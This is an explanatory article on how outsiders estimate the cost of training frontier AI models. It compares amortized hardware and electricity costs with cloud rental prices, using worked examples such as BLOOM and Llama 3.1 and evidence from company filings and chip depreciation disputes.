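# Estimating what it costs to train a frontier AI model: amortized hardware versus cloud rental prices

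## Deciding what to count: the final run, the experiments and the staff

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until it performs its task well. Developers rarely publish what this costs, so outsiders estimate it, and their estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of twenty. For example, training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. At cloud rental prices for the same chips, the cost was about $78 million. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

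Each figure suits a different question. The $40 million figure is useful for judging whether a company can make money by training models year after year, because the same hardware goes on to train or run other models. The $78 million figure is what the work would cost someone who owns no hardware and has to rent it. The $800 million figure is the capital a newcomer would need before training starts, and much of it is at risk if the model fails.

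The $40 million and $800 million figures come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025). The paper is the main public attempt to price frontier models, which it defines as models that were among the top ten in training compute when they were released. Its six authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, and at Stanford University. The $78 million figure comes from the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The AI Index funded the study, two of the study's authors also worked on the Index, and the study includes the Index's rental-price estimates. The $40 million and $78 million figures are therefore closely related estimates of one training run at two prices, and their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

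The final training run is the one that produces the released model, excluding the experiments and failed attempts before it. It takes place on GPUs (graphics processing units, most of them from Nvidia) or on TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips that Google designed for its own use and, at the time of the study, rented out but did not sell. Researchers measure the work in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Dividing the FLOP a run required by the FLOP one chip performed in an hour gives the chip-hours. Amortization spreads the cost of a purchase over the time in which it loses its value. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, and they count only the value lost during a run toward that run's cost.

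Every method multiplies chip-hours by a price, so an estimator must first decide which chip-hours to count. The $40 million and $78 million estimates cover only the final run. This is convenient because outsiders can often work out the size of a final run from what a developer publishes, while most experiments are never made public. But it leaves out the work that made the final run possible. That omission is central to the dispute over the low training cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model.

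### Counting a model's whole development

Cottier and colleagues included more costs for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. For these, they also counted research staff pay and the compute used for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular uses). The estimates still omit operations staff, data center employees, data center buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

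Nobody outside the companies knows how many chip-hours the experiments took. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" therefore multiplies the compute of the final run by a factor that it estimates has a 90% chance of being between 1.2 and 4. It assumes the factor is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the median is √(1.2 × 4), or about 2.2. At that median, a model whose final run used 10 million chip-hours would have used about 22 million in all.

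The evidence for this factor consists of four cases:

- **GPT-3.** The smaller versions that OpenAI described alongside the largest one add about 14% to its compute, which gives a factor of 1.14. The authors regard this as a floor, since failed runs and unpublished experiments do not appear in it.
- **BLOOM.** Smaller models took about 63% of the compute in this open research project, which implies a factor of about 2.7.
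- **OPT-175B.** Its developers put their total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than that of the largest run.
- **Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole.** One published estimate had one unit of compute going to experiments for every two going to training, a factor of 1.5. "Training" there includes some retraining and tuning that others would call experiments.

The authors chose the upper end of 4 by judgement, because they thought it plausible that a developer needs several large experiments before committing to a final run. All four cases date from 2022 or earlier, and none concerns GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, the two most expensive models to which the authors applied the factor.

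Estimating staff costs required more guesswork. The authors multiplied the number of contributors by the share of a full-time job each gave to the project, by annual pay, and by the length of the project. They counted the contributors named in each model's research paper. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a contributor gave between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%.

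The pay estimate averages data from two salary websites, levels.fyi and aipaygrad.es, which gives a base salary of $140,000 to $160,000. Taxes and benefits added 25% to 40% of that, and equity, or pay in company shares, added $35,000 to $490,000. The median total was $330,000 a year. At median values, the 284 people on GPT-4's list amount to about 57 full-time workers, who would cost about $19 million for each year of development. Equity is the most uncertain part of the estimate, particularly for OpenAI in its early years, when its shares were hard to value.

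With equity included, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total across the four models, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19% to 33%. GPT-4's hardware cost about $90 million over the whole development, up from $4 million for GPT-3. If hardware was 47% to 64% of GPT-4's total, developing the model cost roughly $140 million to $190 million, and the familiar $40 million is less than a third of that. The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the list of contributors grew from 25 names to 284. The paper warns against projecting this share forward from so few models.

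The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high. Google trained the model on its own TPUs, which cost it less than chips bought from another company, so the hardware cost is unusually low. The staff cost may also be inflated, because Google's paper lists 941 contributors. To try to correct for this, the estimate assumes that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" gave a median of about 1% of their time each. At that rate, they add up to only four or five full-time workers. If the staff estimate is still too high, most of the error must come from the other 513 people, whose workloads are also guesses.

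### Testing the multiplier against company spending

Better evidence on experiments arrived when AI companies began to disclose their finances. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models they released. They took total spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, from the listing documents, and for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

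| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 10 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about 4 |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about 8 |

All three ratios exceed both the study's median of 2.2 and its upper bound of 4, though the lowest is only slightly above 4. The individual numbers are uncertain.

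For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and counted $2 billion as research spending for 2024. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

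The estimate of about $500 million for OpenAI's final runs depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, the lowest values give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would account for about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Neither extreme is likely, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. But the ratio of R&D compute spending to final-run spending, estimated at 10, could easily be 7 or 14.

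MiniMax's share of spending on final runs depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated final-run cost, and estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two companies, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for only the first three quarters of 2025, almost the same sum as Denain and Wu give for four quarters. If the shorter period is correct, a full year's spending was higher and the share on final runs was lower. Z.ai's total includes the fees it paid to outside providers but not the cost of its own machines, so its 12.3% share is more likely too high than too low.

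This only partly refutes the factor of 2.2, because the two numbers measure different things. Cottier and colleagues set out to estimate the compute used to develop one model. A company's R&D spending also covers basic research, synthetic training data, models that are never released and early work on the next generation. Some of that work would have happened without the model, and some will benefit several later models, so charging all of it to this year's releases overstates what they cost to develop.

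Growth in spending makes the overstatement worse. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year. If it grew at that pace in 2024, and the work on a model comes two quarters before its release rather than one, spending on the 2024 models was about 25% lower than they calculated, and the ratio falls from 10 to 8.

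A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more often while researchers wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs. Denain and Wu give this as a reason not to read their shares of spending as shares of computation. Measured in FLOP, final runs would take a larger part of the total. The same idle time suggests that Cottier and colleagues' factor is too low for estimating costs. They derived some of their evidence from FLOP, as with GPT-3's smaller versions, but applied the factor to chip-hours, which a developer pays for whether the chip is busy or not. If experiments use chips less efficiently, the factor should be higher for chip-hours than for FLOP.

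The right multiplier may also differ between companies. A company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three uncertain data points are not enough to show whether it holds. For models from 2024 onwards, 2.2 looks low and a range that stops at 4 looks too narrow, though the evidence does not justify using 10 instead.

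### An earlier and higher estimate for GPT-4

The same disagreement had already come up over GPT-4. Yafah Edelman had earlier estimated the model's total cost from AI companies' spending and the investment they receive. Edelman thought that renting the hardware for the final run alone would cost about $60 million on a long commitment. One reader calculated that Edelman's total was about seven times that, or a little above $400 million, and called the ratio "wild". It would mean that 86% of the compute went on testing before the final run. The reader would accept a factor of two, or perhaps three.

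The reader also objected that hardware stays useful after training. If OpenAI bought 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for $375 million and used them for 18 months, with six months of testing, three of training and nine of serving customers, only half of the purchase, about $188 million, would count toward the cost of developing the model.

Edelman answered that the correct accounting depends on the question. Subtracting the resale value of the chips is a mistake, for example, if the question is how much capital a lone newcomer would need or how much a company is betting on the future profits of a frontier model, because the resale value itself depends on whether AI turns out to be profitable. Edelman thought A100s might have become worth more than OpenAI paid for them, and admitted having little confidence in the choice of method. Another participant, who had managed large cloud budgets, added that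 real costs always exceed the purchase price multiplied by a depreciation rate, because customers do not use all the chips' capacity immediately after training ends, and a company that sells its chips may be unable to buy new ones when it needs them.

Later evidence favours Edelman's ratio of seven, which lies between the figures for MiniMax and OpenAI. But Edelman also started from company spending, so the ratio has the same weakness as those figures. Nobody has shown that GPT-4's development took seven times the compute of its final run.

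### What share-sale filings can settle

Public companies must publish detailed accounts, which allow a rough check on the study's staff estimate. According to the Epoch AI breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff thus made up 25% and 28% of the two items together, just below the study's range of 29% to 49%. However, these companies mostly rent their compute, while the study uses amortized hardware costs, which average about half the cloud price. Halving the compute spending to adjust for this raises the staff shares to about 40% and 44%, well inside the range. These shares are somewhat too high because the staff figures include employees who do no research.

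The largest new source is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. Companies file this document before selling shares to the public. Its "compute efficiency" measure is of little use for costing a model. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the measure is revenue divided by the total cost of compute, which was $11.6 billion divided by $5.6 billion, or 2.08, in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra, an investor-research site, points out that this cost includes much besides serving customers.

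Elsewhere, the filing separates research from serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers. These figures are firmer than those outsiders had for 2025, for which Epoch AI had to rely on press reports that suggested $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

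A figure for all R&D combines final runs with experiments, so it can't be used to check the multiplier. It sets an upper limit on the cost of the final runs, and a closer estimate requires a ratio from another company. If Anthropic resembled the three companies in the table, and R&D took only just over half of the bill, its final runs in those six months would have cost between $0.4 billion and $1 billion. Anthropic has also started to publish how it allocates its compute, with a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company.

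## Pricing a run from hardware purchases and electricity

Where the data allow it, Cottier and colleagues recommend calculating the price of a chip-hour from hardware and electricity costs instead of rental prices. The calculation takes the purchase cost of the chips and the equipment around them, works out how much of that value the run used up, and adds the cost of electricity. They prefer this method because developers of large models usually pay less than public rental rates, and because other people can check and correct each part of the estimate separately.

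### From one chip to a cluster

A chip can't train a large model on its own. It sits in a server, usually with seven others, alongside ordinary processors and memory, and switches and cables connect the servers to one another. The acquisition cost covers all of this:

Acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

The server factor is the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server divided by eight times the price of a single chip. For the A100, the generation before the H100, it is $199,000 ÷ (8 × $15,000), or 1.66. For the two generations before that, it is 1.69 and 1.54. For every other chip, including TPUs, the estimate uses the average, about 1.64.

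The networking multiplier comes from an estimate based on Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters, in which connections between servers make up 19% of the total cost. The servers make up the other 81%, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23. Another expert estimated the networking share at 10% to 20% for A100 clusters. At 10%, the estimated hardware cost would be about a tenth lower.

The server factor may be too high for newer hardware. It is based on the prices of Nvidia's ready-built DGX servers, because the authors found little on the prices of the HGX servers that suit large clusters better. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a full H100 server sells for about 38% more than its eight chips. Using a factor of 1.38 instead of 1.64 would cut the hardware cost by 16%.

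### The value a run uses up

Cottier and colleagues tie the hardware's loss of value to progress in chips. They take the performance that a dollar buys to grow by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.38. If a dollar buys 1.38 times as much computing as it did a year ago, a year-old chip should be worth 1 ÷ 1.38, or 72%, of its original price. The value at the start of training is therefore:

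Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ e^(0.322 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts powers of ten into powers of e. For GPUs, time is counted from 90 days after the chip goes on sale, to allow for delivery. For TPUs, it is counted from the day Google announces the chip. If nobody has disclosed when training began, the authors count back from the model's publication by the length of the run plus 60 days for evaluation and writing. If the length is also unknown, they assume 33 days, the median in their data.

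An exact calculation of the value lost during the run needs both the number of chips and the length of the run:

Exact hardware cost = start value per chip × number of chips × (1 − e^(−0.322 × years of training))

Outsiders often know only the product of the two, the chip-hours. The authors therefore use a linear shortcut, in which 8,760 is the number of hours in a year:

Hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

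The shortcut applies the hardware's initial daily loss in dollars to the whole run, but the daily loss shrinks as the hardware's value falls. The shortcut therefore always overstates the cost slightly, and more so for longer runs. Over a full year, it gives a loss of 32% instead of the correct 28%. For a 33-day run, it overstates the cost by about 1.5%, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

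### Electricity

The energy cost follows from a chain of multiplications:

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power in kW × average load × data center overhead × price per kWh

Rated power is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove at full load, scaled up from the chip to its share of the server. Chips rarely draw that much throughout a run, so the estimate uses an average load of 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. The overhead factor for cooling and power distribution is 1.1 for the largest data center owners, such as Google and Microsoft, and 1.25 for everyone else. The electricity price is the average industrial rate in the year of publication. Across the frontier models, energy averages 9% of the total cost, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the server and 17% for networking.

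### A worked example: BLOOM

BLOOM-176B is a useful example because its developers published its chip-hours. The paper gives only the final estimates, so the table reconstructs the calculation. The 1,161,261 A100-hours and the $15,000 chip price are the paper's inputs. The other inputs are assumptions: training started in March 2022 (about 1.6 years after the A100 became available), each chip has a rated power of 0.8 kW, and the electricity price is 8 cents per kWh.

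| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at the start of training | $30,600 ÷ e^(0.322 × 1.6) | $18,300 |
| Chip-years | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 132.6 |
| Hardware value used up | $18,300 × 132.6 × 0.322 | $0.78 million |
| Electricity used | 1,161,261 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 | 871,000 kWh |
| Electricity cost | 871,000 × $0.08 | $0.07 million |
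| Total | | $0.85 million |

The reconstruction falls between the two figures that Cottier and colleagues give, $0.8 million and $0.9 million. Changing the assumptions has little effect. If training had begun three months earlier or later, the hardware cost would change by about 8%. The example doubles the A100's rated power of 400 watts, taken from Epoch AI's chip data, to allow for the rest of the server. Doubling the electricity price as well would bring the total to only $0.92 million. The linear shortcut adds about $40,000. The run used 384 chips, which implies 126 days of training, and the exact formula then gives $0.74 million for the hardware.

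### Chips that had no price

TPUs have no sale price, so the authors made a low and a high estimate of what each one cost Google. The low estimate starts from the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 system, about $8,700 per chip, and adjusts it for the TPU's relative performance and the difference in release dates. For the TPU v4, which has 28% of the H100's performance, this gives about $3,600, or $2,200 without the server parts. This estimate excludes the cost of designing the chip. The high estimate is what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for, about $12,100, which includes Nvidia's profit.

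The study takes the geometric mean of the low and high estimates (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. The same method gives between $5,000 and $5,500 for each TPU generation from v1 to v4. Each generation's high estimate is about four to five times its low one, so the similar results don't show that the figures are accurate.

Later evidence points to a lower price for the v4. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders their production. You et al. added up the cost of the parts, allowed for a Broadcom margin of around 60%, and estimated about $3,400 per v4, with a range of $2,700 to $4,500. If they are right, the study overstates the hardware cost of models trained on that chip by about half. Applying the $5,000 figure to newer chips would instead understate their cost, because the same method gives $6,000 for the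 v5p and $12,000 for the v7. Firmer figures may follow because, according to Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers.

### How far off an estimate can be

Cottier and colleagues measured the combined error by repeatedly drawing a random value for each input from a set range and recalculating the cost. For models trained on GPUs, 90% of the results fell between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate, compared with 0.2 to 5 times for TPUs. Applied to the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, the GPU range is $12 million to $160 million.

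Chip-hours contribute most of this error for GPUs, because the authors consider them accurate only to within a factor of three. They consider GPU prices accurate to within a factor of two and TPU prices to within a factor of four. An estimate for a model like BLOOM, whose chip-hours are public, should therefore have a much narrower error range than estimates in general.

### How fast do AI chips lose value?

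The estimates assume that hardware depreciates by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Lowering that rate to 0.10 reduced estimated costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. An extreme rate of 0.30, at which hardware loses half its value every year, increased them by 30%. The changes are modest because faster depreciation lowers the hardware's value when training begins but increases the share of that value the run uses up.

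This offset depends on the hardware having aged. New chips have not yet lost value, so the cost rises in step with the rate and more than doubles at 0.30. The 30% average doesn't show this effect, which matters most for developers who train on each new generation of chips as soon as it arrives.

Newer data support the average growth rate but not the assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (0.17 orders of magnitude), which is inside the tested range. Growth was only 6% a year (about 0.03) from 2023 to mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year (about 0.30) as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The slower rate is far below any the study tested, and would cut the hardware cost of a run on new chips by about four-fifths. These figures are averages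 across all chips bought and use rated peak performance, so they are only a loose guide to the value of any one older chip.

Actual prices have fallen more slowly than the curve predicts. In the study's own price data, the A100 cost $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, while the curve predicts about $9,000 by March 2022. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its 2022 value and that the six-year-old A100 has kept most of its value. Under the curve, a chip would keep only about 28% of its value after four years and 14% after six. However, these resale prices could drop quickly if demand for computing weakened.

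The useful life of AI chips is also at issue in a public dispute over company accounts. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, he thinks chips have an economic life of two to three years, while the companies spread the cost over four to six. Nvidia replied that its customers base their four to six years on observed use. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three years, though it invites corrections. The companies also disagree with each other. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that in early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its own to five and a half.

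Companies charge an equal share of the purchase price each year, while the study charges a fixed percentage of the hardware's remaining value. This choice significantly affects the estimated cost of training BLOOM.

| Assumption | Hardware cost of BLOOM's final run |
|---|---|
| Loses 21% of its value a year (rate 0.10) | $0.65 million |
| Loses 28% a year (rate 0.14, the study's choice) | $0.78 million |
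| Loses 50% a year (rate 0.30) | $0.93 million |
| Equal charges over six years | $0.68 million |
| Equal charges over three years | $1.35 million |
| Equal charges over two years | $2.03 million |

The last two rows include no resale value for the hardware at the end of its life. Cooper points out that a company planning to sell its equipment after three years should subtract the expected sale price before dividing up the cost. If the hardware sold for 38% of its original price, as the study's curve implies, the three-year figure would fall from $1.35 million to $0.84 million. Different assumptions about resale value therefore account for much of the gap between the two camps.

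Evidence on physical wear does not support assuming a short life for GPUs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google and Microsoft kept older Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years. At one research cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year, although these rates are based on six replacements in total. They support the study's decision to ignore breakdowns, which was previously based only on weaker evidence from BLOOM's own cluster.

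Developers do stop using chips for the most demanding work sooner. Across five recent designs, Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a chip came a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, a chip can still serve users or train smaller models, but it probably earns less. Zeoli also argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, which favours a curve like the study's over equal yearly charges.

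Revenue is a poor test of who is right about chip lifetimes. Blockworks cites an analysis by Azeem Azhar in which AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of recorded depreciation. But the $21 billion depends on the disputed lifetimes, and shorter lifetimes could raise depreciation above revenue. The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026, when Rajgopal (2026) warned in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips in working order do not prove the accounting right.

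A two-year life with no resale value looks hard to defend given this evidence. Under the remaining assumptions, BLOOM's hardware cost varies by less than a factor of two. The study also applies a single rate to chips, servers and networking, a weakness that has received too little attention. Cooper criticises US accounting rules for not requiring companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, and the same criticism applies here. If cables and switches outlast the chips, the formula overstates their cost.

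### Costs outside the formula

The estimate leaves out interest on the money spent on hardware, and that interest may be large. Each percentage point of annual interest on the hardware's remaining value adds about 3% to the hardware cost. At 10% interest, for example, BLOOM's hardware cost of $0.78 million would rise by about $0.24 million.

The formula also omits idle time between runs, when the hardware still loses value. If a cluster is in use three-quarters of the time and its owner spreads the cost of the idle hours across the runs, the hardware cost of each run rises by a third. The formula also leaves out the cost of buildings, maintenance staff and training data. Because of these omissions, the method tends to understate what a developer spends, except where its hardware prices or depreciation rate are too high.

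### Paying for the whole cluster first

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, argues that figures such as $1 billion for a training run are misleading because a company must first pay for the entire training system. Nesov estimates that the leading systems of 2024 cost $5 billion to $7 billion, and that those under construction for 2026 will cost $35 billion to $45 billion.

Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of acquiring the hardware is 10 to 100 times the amortized cost. Buying BLOOM's 384 chips new, at $30,600 each, would have cost $11.8 million, fifteen times the hardware value the run used up.

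The ratio of acquisition cost to amortized cost depends mainly on how long the run lasts. A three-month run on new hardware uses up about 8% of the purchase price, so the acquisition cost is about twelve times the amortized cost. For a one-month run, it is about 37 times. A high ratio is therefore not evidence that an amortized estimate is too low.

Acquisition cost is also easier to estimate when the number of chips is known, because the calculation doesn't require a depreciation rate or the length of the run. The study estimates the error in acquisition cost as a factor of 0.5 to 2 for GPUs and 0.2 to 4 for TPUs. But acquisition cost covers only chips, servers and networking. A newcomer building its own data center would also have to pay for the building, cooling and power supply before training could start.

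## Pricing a run from cloud rental rates, and why the answer differs

Estimating a run from rental prices takes a single multiplication:

Cloud rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The rental method needs no purchase price, depreciation rate or electricity bill, so it works for some runs that the hardware method can't handle. Choosing the rental price is difficult because one customer may pay twice as much as another for the same chip on the same day, depending on the provider, contract length and the customer's bargaining power.

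### Choosing a price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues draw on a database of 90 rental rates from 2015 to 2023. They first look for the right chip's price at the provider the developer most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's own labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, which partnered with Microsoft. They then estimate when the developer arranged the hardware by subtracting the length of the run (33 days if unknown) and two months for preparation from the model's publication date. They use the price closest to that estimated date. The two months are an educated guess, but a different guess would change little because the database holds few prices and those prices were fairly stable.

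Cloud providers charge several rates for the same chip. The on-demand rate, which lets a customer leave at any time, is usually the highest, and customers who commit to one or three years pay less. The study uses the three-year rate by default, even for a run that lasted a month. The researchers had asked several providers for custom quotes and found that real prices could be much lower than public ones. They judged that the public three-year rate was closest, on average, to what a developer would be quoted, even for a shorter commitment.

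Where the database has no price for a given chip, provider and date, the estimate uses a price from another time or for a similar chip. This was probably common, since there are only 90 rates for about two dozen kinds of chip over eight years.

### Why renting costs about twice as much

The rental estimates average about twice the amortized ones. One reason is that a cloud provider has to recover costs the amortized formula omits (buildings, maintenance, staff, interest and idle chips) and also wants to make a profit.

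The BLOOM run shows roughly how large these items are. Its amortized cost was about $0.85 million, and the study's rental estimate is $1.99 million. The table accounts for the difference under the assumptions that the provider earns 15% a year on the hardware's remaining value and that its chips are idle a quarter of the time.

| Item | BLOOM's final run |
|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and electricity | $0.85 million |
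| Return on the hardware (interest and profit) | $0.36 million |
| Idle hardware | $0.38 million |
| Remainder: buildings, maintenance, staff, any further margin | $0.40 million |
| Rental estimate | $1.99 million |

The 15% is in line with *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that large contracts of four to five years usually earn providers a yearly return in the teens. The idle share is only a guess. If chips were idle a tenth of the time instead, that item would shrink to about $0.13 million and the remainder would grow by the difference.

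Public prices also tend to exceed what customers pay. Most rental business is done under private contracts of six months or longer, and SemiAnalysis warns that buyers may not be paying the posted rates. Posted rates often change only after contract prices have moved. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100-hour was $3.53, still 29% above the $2.74 on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

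The difference between the two methods averages twofold but varies widely between models. The next table compares rental estimates from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, published by Stanford's HAI institute, with amortized estimates from Epoch AI's current data. The report is the successor to the edition with the $78 million estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI worked on both sets of figures.

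| Model | Chip maker | Rental | Amortized | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nvidia | $4 million | $2 million | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Nvidia | $79 million | $40 million | 2 |
| PaLM (540B) | Google | $12 million | $3 million | 4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | $192 million | $30 million | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia | $170 million | $50 million | 3.4 |
| Grok-2 | Nvidia | $107 million | $30 million | 3.6 |

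The ratios are rough because Epoch AI rounds its estimates heavily, but the gap is clearly widest for the two Google models. The amortized method uses an estimate of what a TPU cost Google, while the rental method uses the price Google Cloud charges customers, which includes Google's margin. If the TPU v4 cost Google less than the study assumed, as later evidence suggests, the true gap for models trained on it is even wider.

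### When the rental price is the real cost

For a developer that rents its chips, the rental bill is the actual cost of the computing. The clearest case is MiniMax, which uses only cloud services for its R&D compute, as Denain and Wu note. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the reinforcement-learning stage (training by trial and reward) of the company's MiniMax-M1 model at about 258,000 H800-hours and $0.53 million, or $2.05 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China under US export rules. An amortized estimate for MiniMax would cover the costs its cloud provider bears but omit the provider's margin, which MiniMax also pays.

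Much larger developers also commonly rent chips. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which can cover tens of thousands of chips. These labs negotiate their prices, so a public rate can still overstate their costs. They also pay for every hour of the contract, even when no training run is using the chips. For example, a lab that trains for three months on a three-year contract gets the low rate only because it also pays for the other 33 months.

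Google doesn't pay the rental price when it trains on its own TPUs, and neither does Meta when it trains on its own GPUs. The rental price may still measure what they give up, since a company that could have rented out its chips loses that income by training on them. This is a good reason to look at rental prices when chips are scarce, but a much weaker one when many would otherwise sit idle.

### Two checks against reported spending

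Cottier and colleagues found only two models where they could compare their estimates with independent figures.

| Model | Reported or inferred cost | Rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The amortized method comes closer to the benchmark for BLOOM, and the rental method comes closer for OPT-175B. This is weak evidence for preferring either method, and the benchmarks are not very reliable.

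The $1.2 million figure for BLOOM is inferred from the project's €3 million grant, not a reported cost. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so it was assigned 37% of the grant, though spending may not have been proportional to energy use. BLOOM's web page puts the whole project at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing. Taking 37% of that gives $0.7 million to $1.9 million, a range that includes the amortized estimate and falls just short of the rental estimate.

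The OPT-175B figure comes from Meta's training log, which gives an approximate rate of $2,500 an hour for the cluster, or $1.98 million over 793.5 hours. If the $2,500 was a rental rate, the test compared one rental price with another. That would help explain why the rental method came closer, but we would learn nothing from it about the cost of owning the hardware.

The amortized estimate was too low both times, as expected given what it omits. The rental estimate was too high once and too low once. With only two models, this pattern could easily be chance.

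### Llama 3.1 at different prices

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test of how much the hourly price matters because Meta published the chip-hours. Training took about 30.8 million H100-hours, so Epoch AI's amortized estimate of $50 million works out to about $1.60 an hour. HAI's estimate of $170 million works out to about $5.50 an hour if it used the same chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $62 million.

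In early 2024, $5.50 was a realistic price for only some customers. The H100 price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes the middle half of prices on one-year contracts and a broad index of the rental market that gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies. The table applies both to Llama 3.1's chip-hours, using the midpoint of the contract range.

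| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Llama 3.1 at that price | Broad index, per hour | Llama 3.1 at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $94 million | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $92 million | $6.62 | $204 million |
| Q1 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $86 million | $5.78 | $178 million |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $62 million | $3.91 | $120 million |
| Q2 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $60 million | $3.34 | $103 million |
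| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $52 million | $2.84 | $87 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $72 million | $2.80 | $86 million |

The HAI estimate is close to the broad index for early 2024 and about twice the contract price. Using a price near the broad index instead of a contract price therefore accounts for a factor of about 2 in the 3.4-fold difference between the two estimates for Llama 3.1. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is the difference between renting at the contract price and the amortized cost of owning the hardware.

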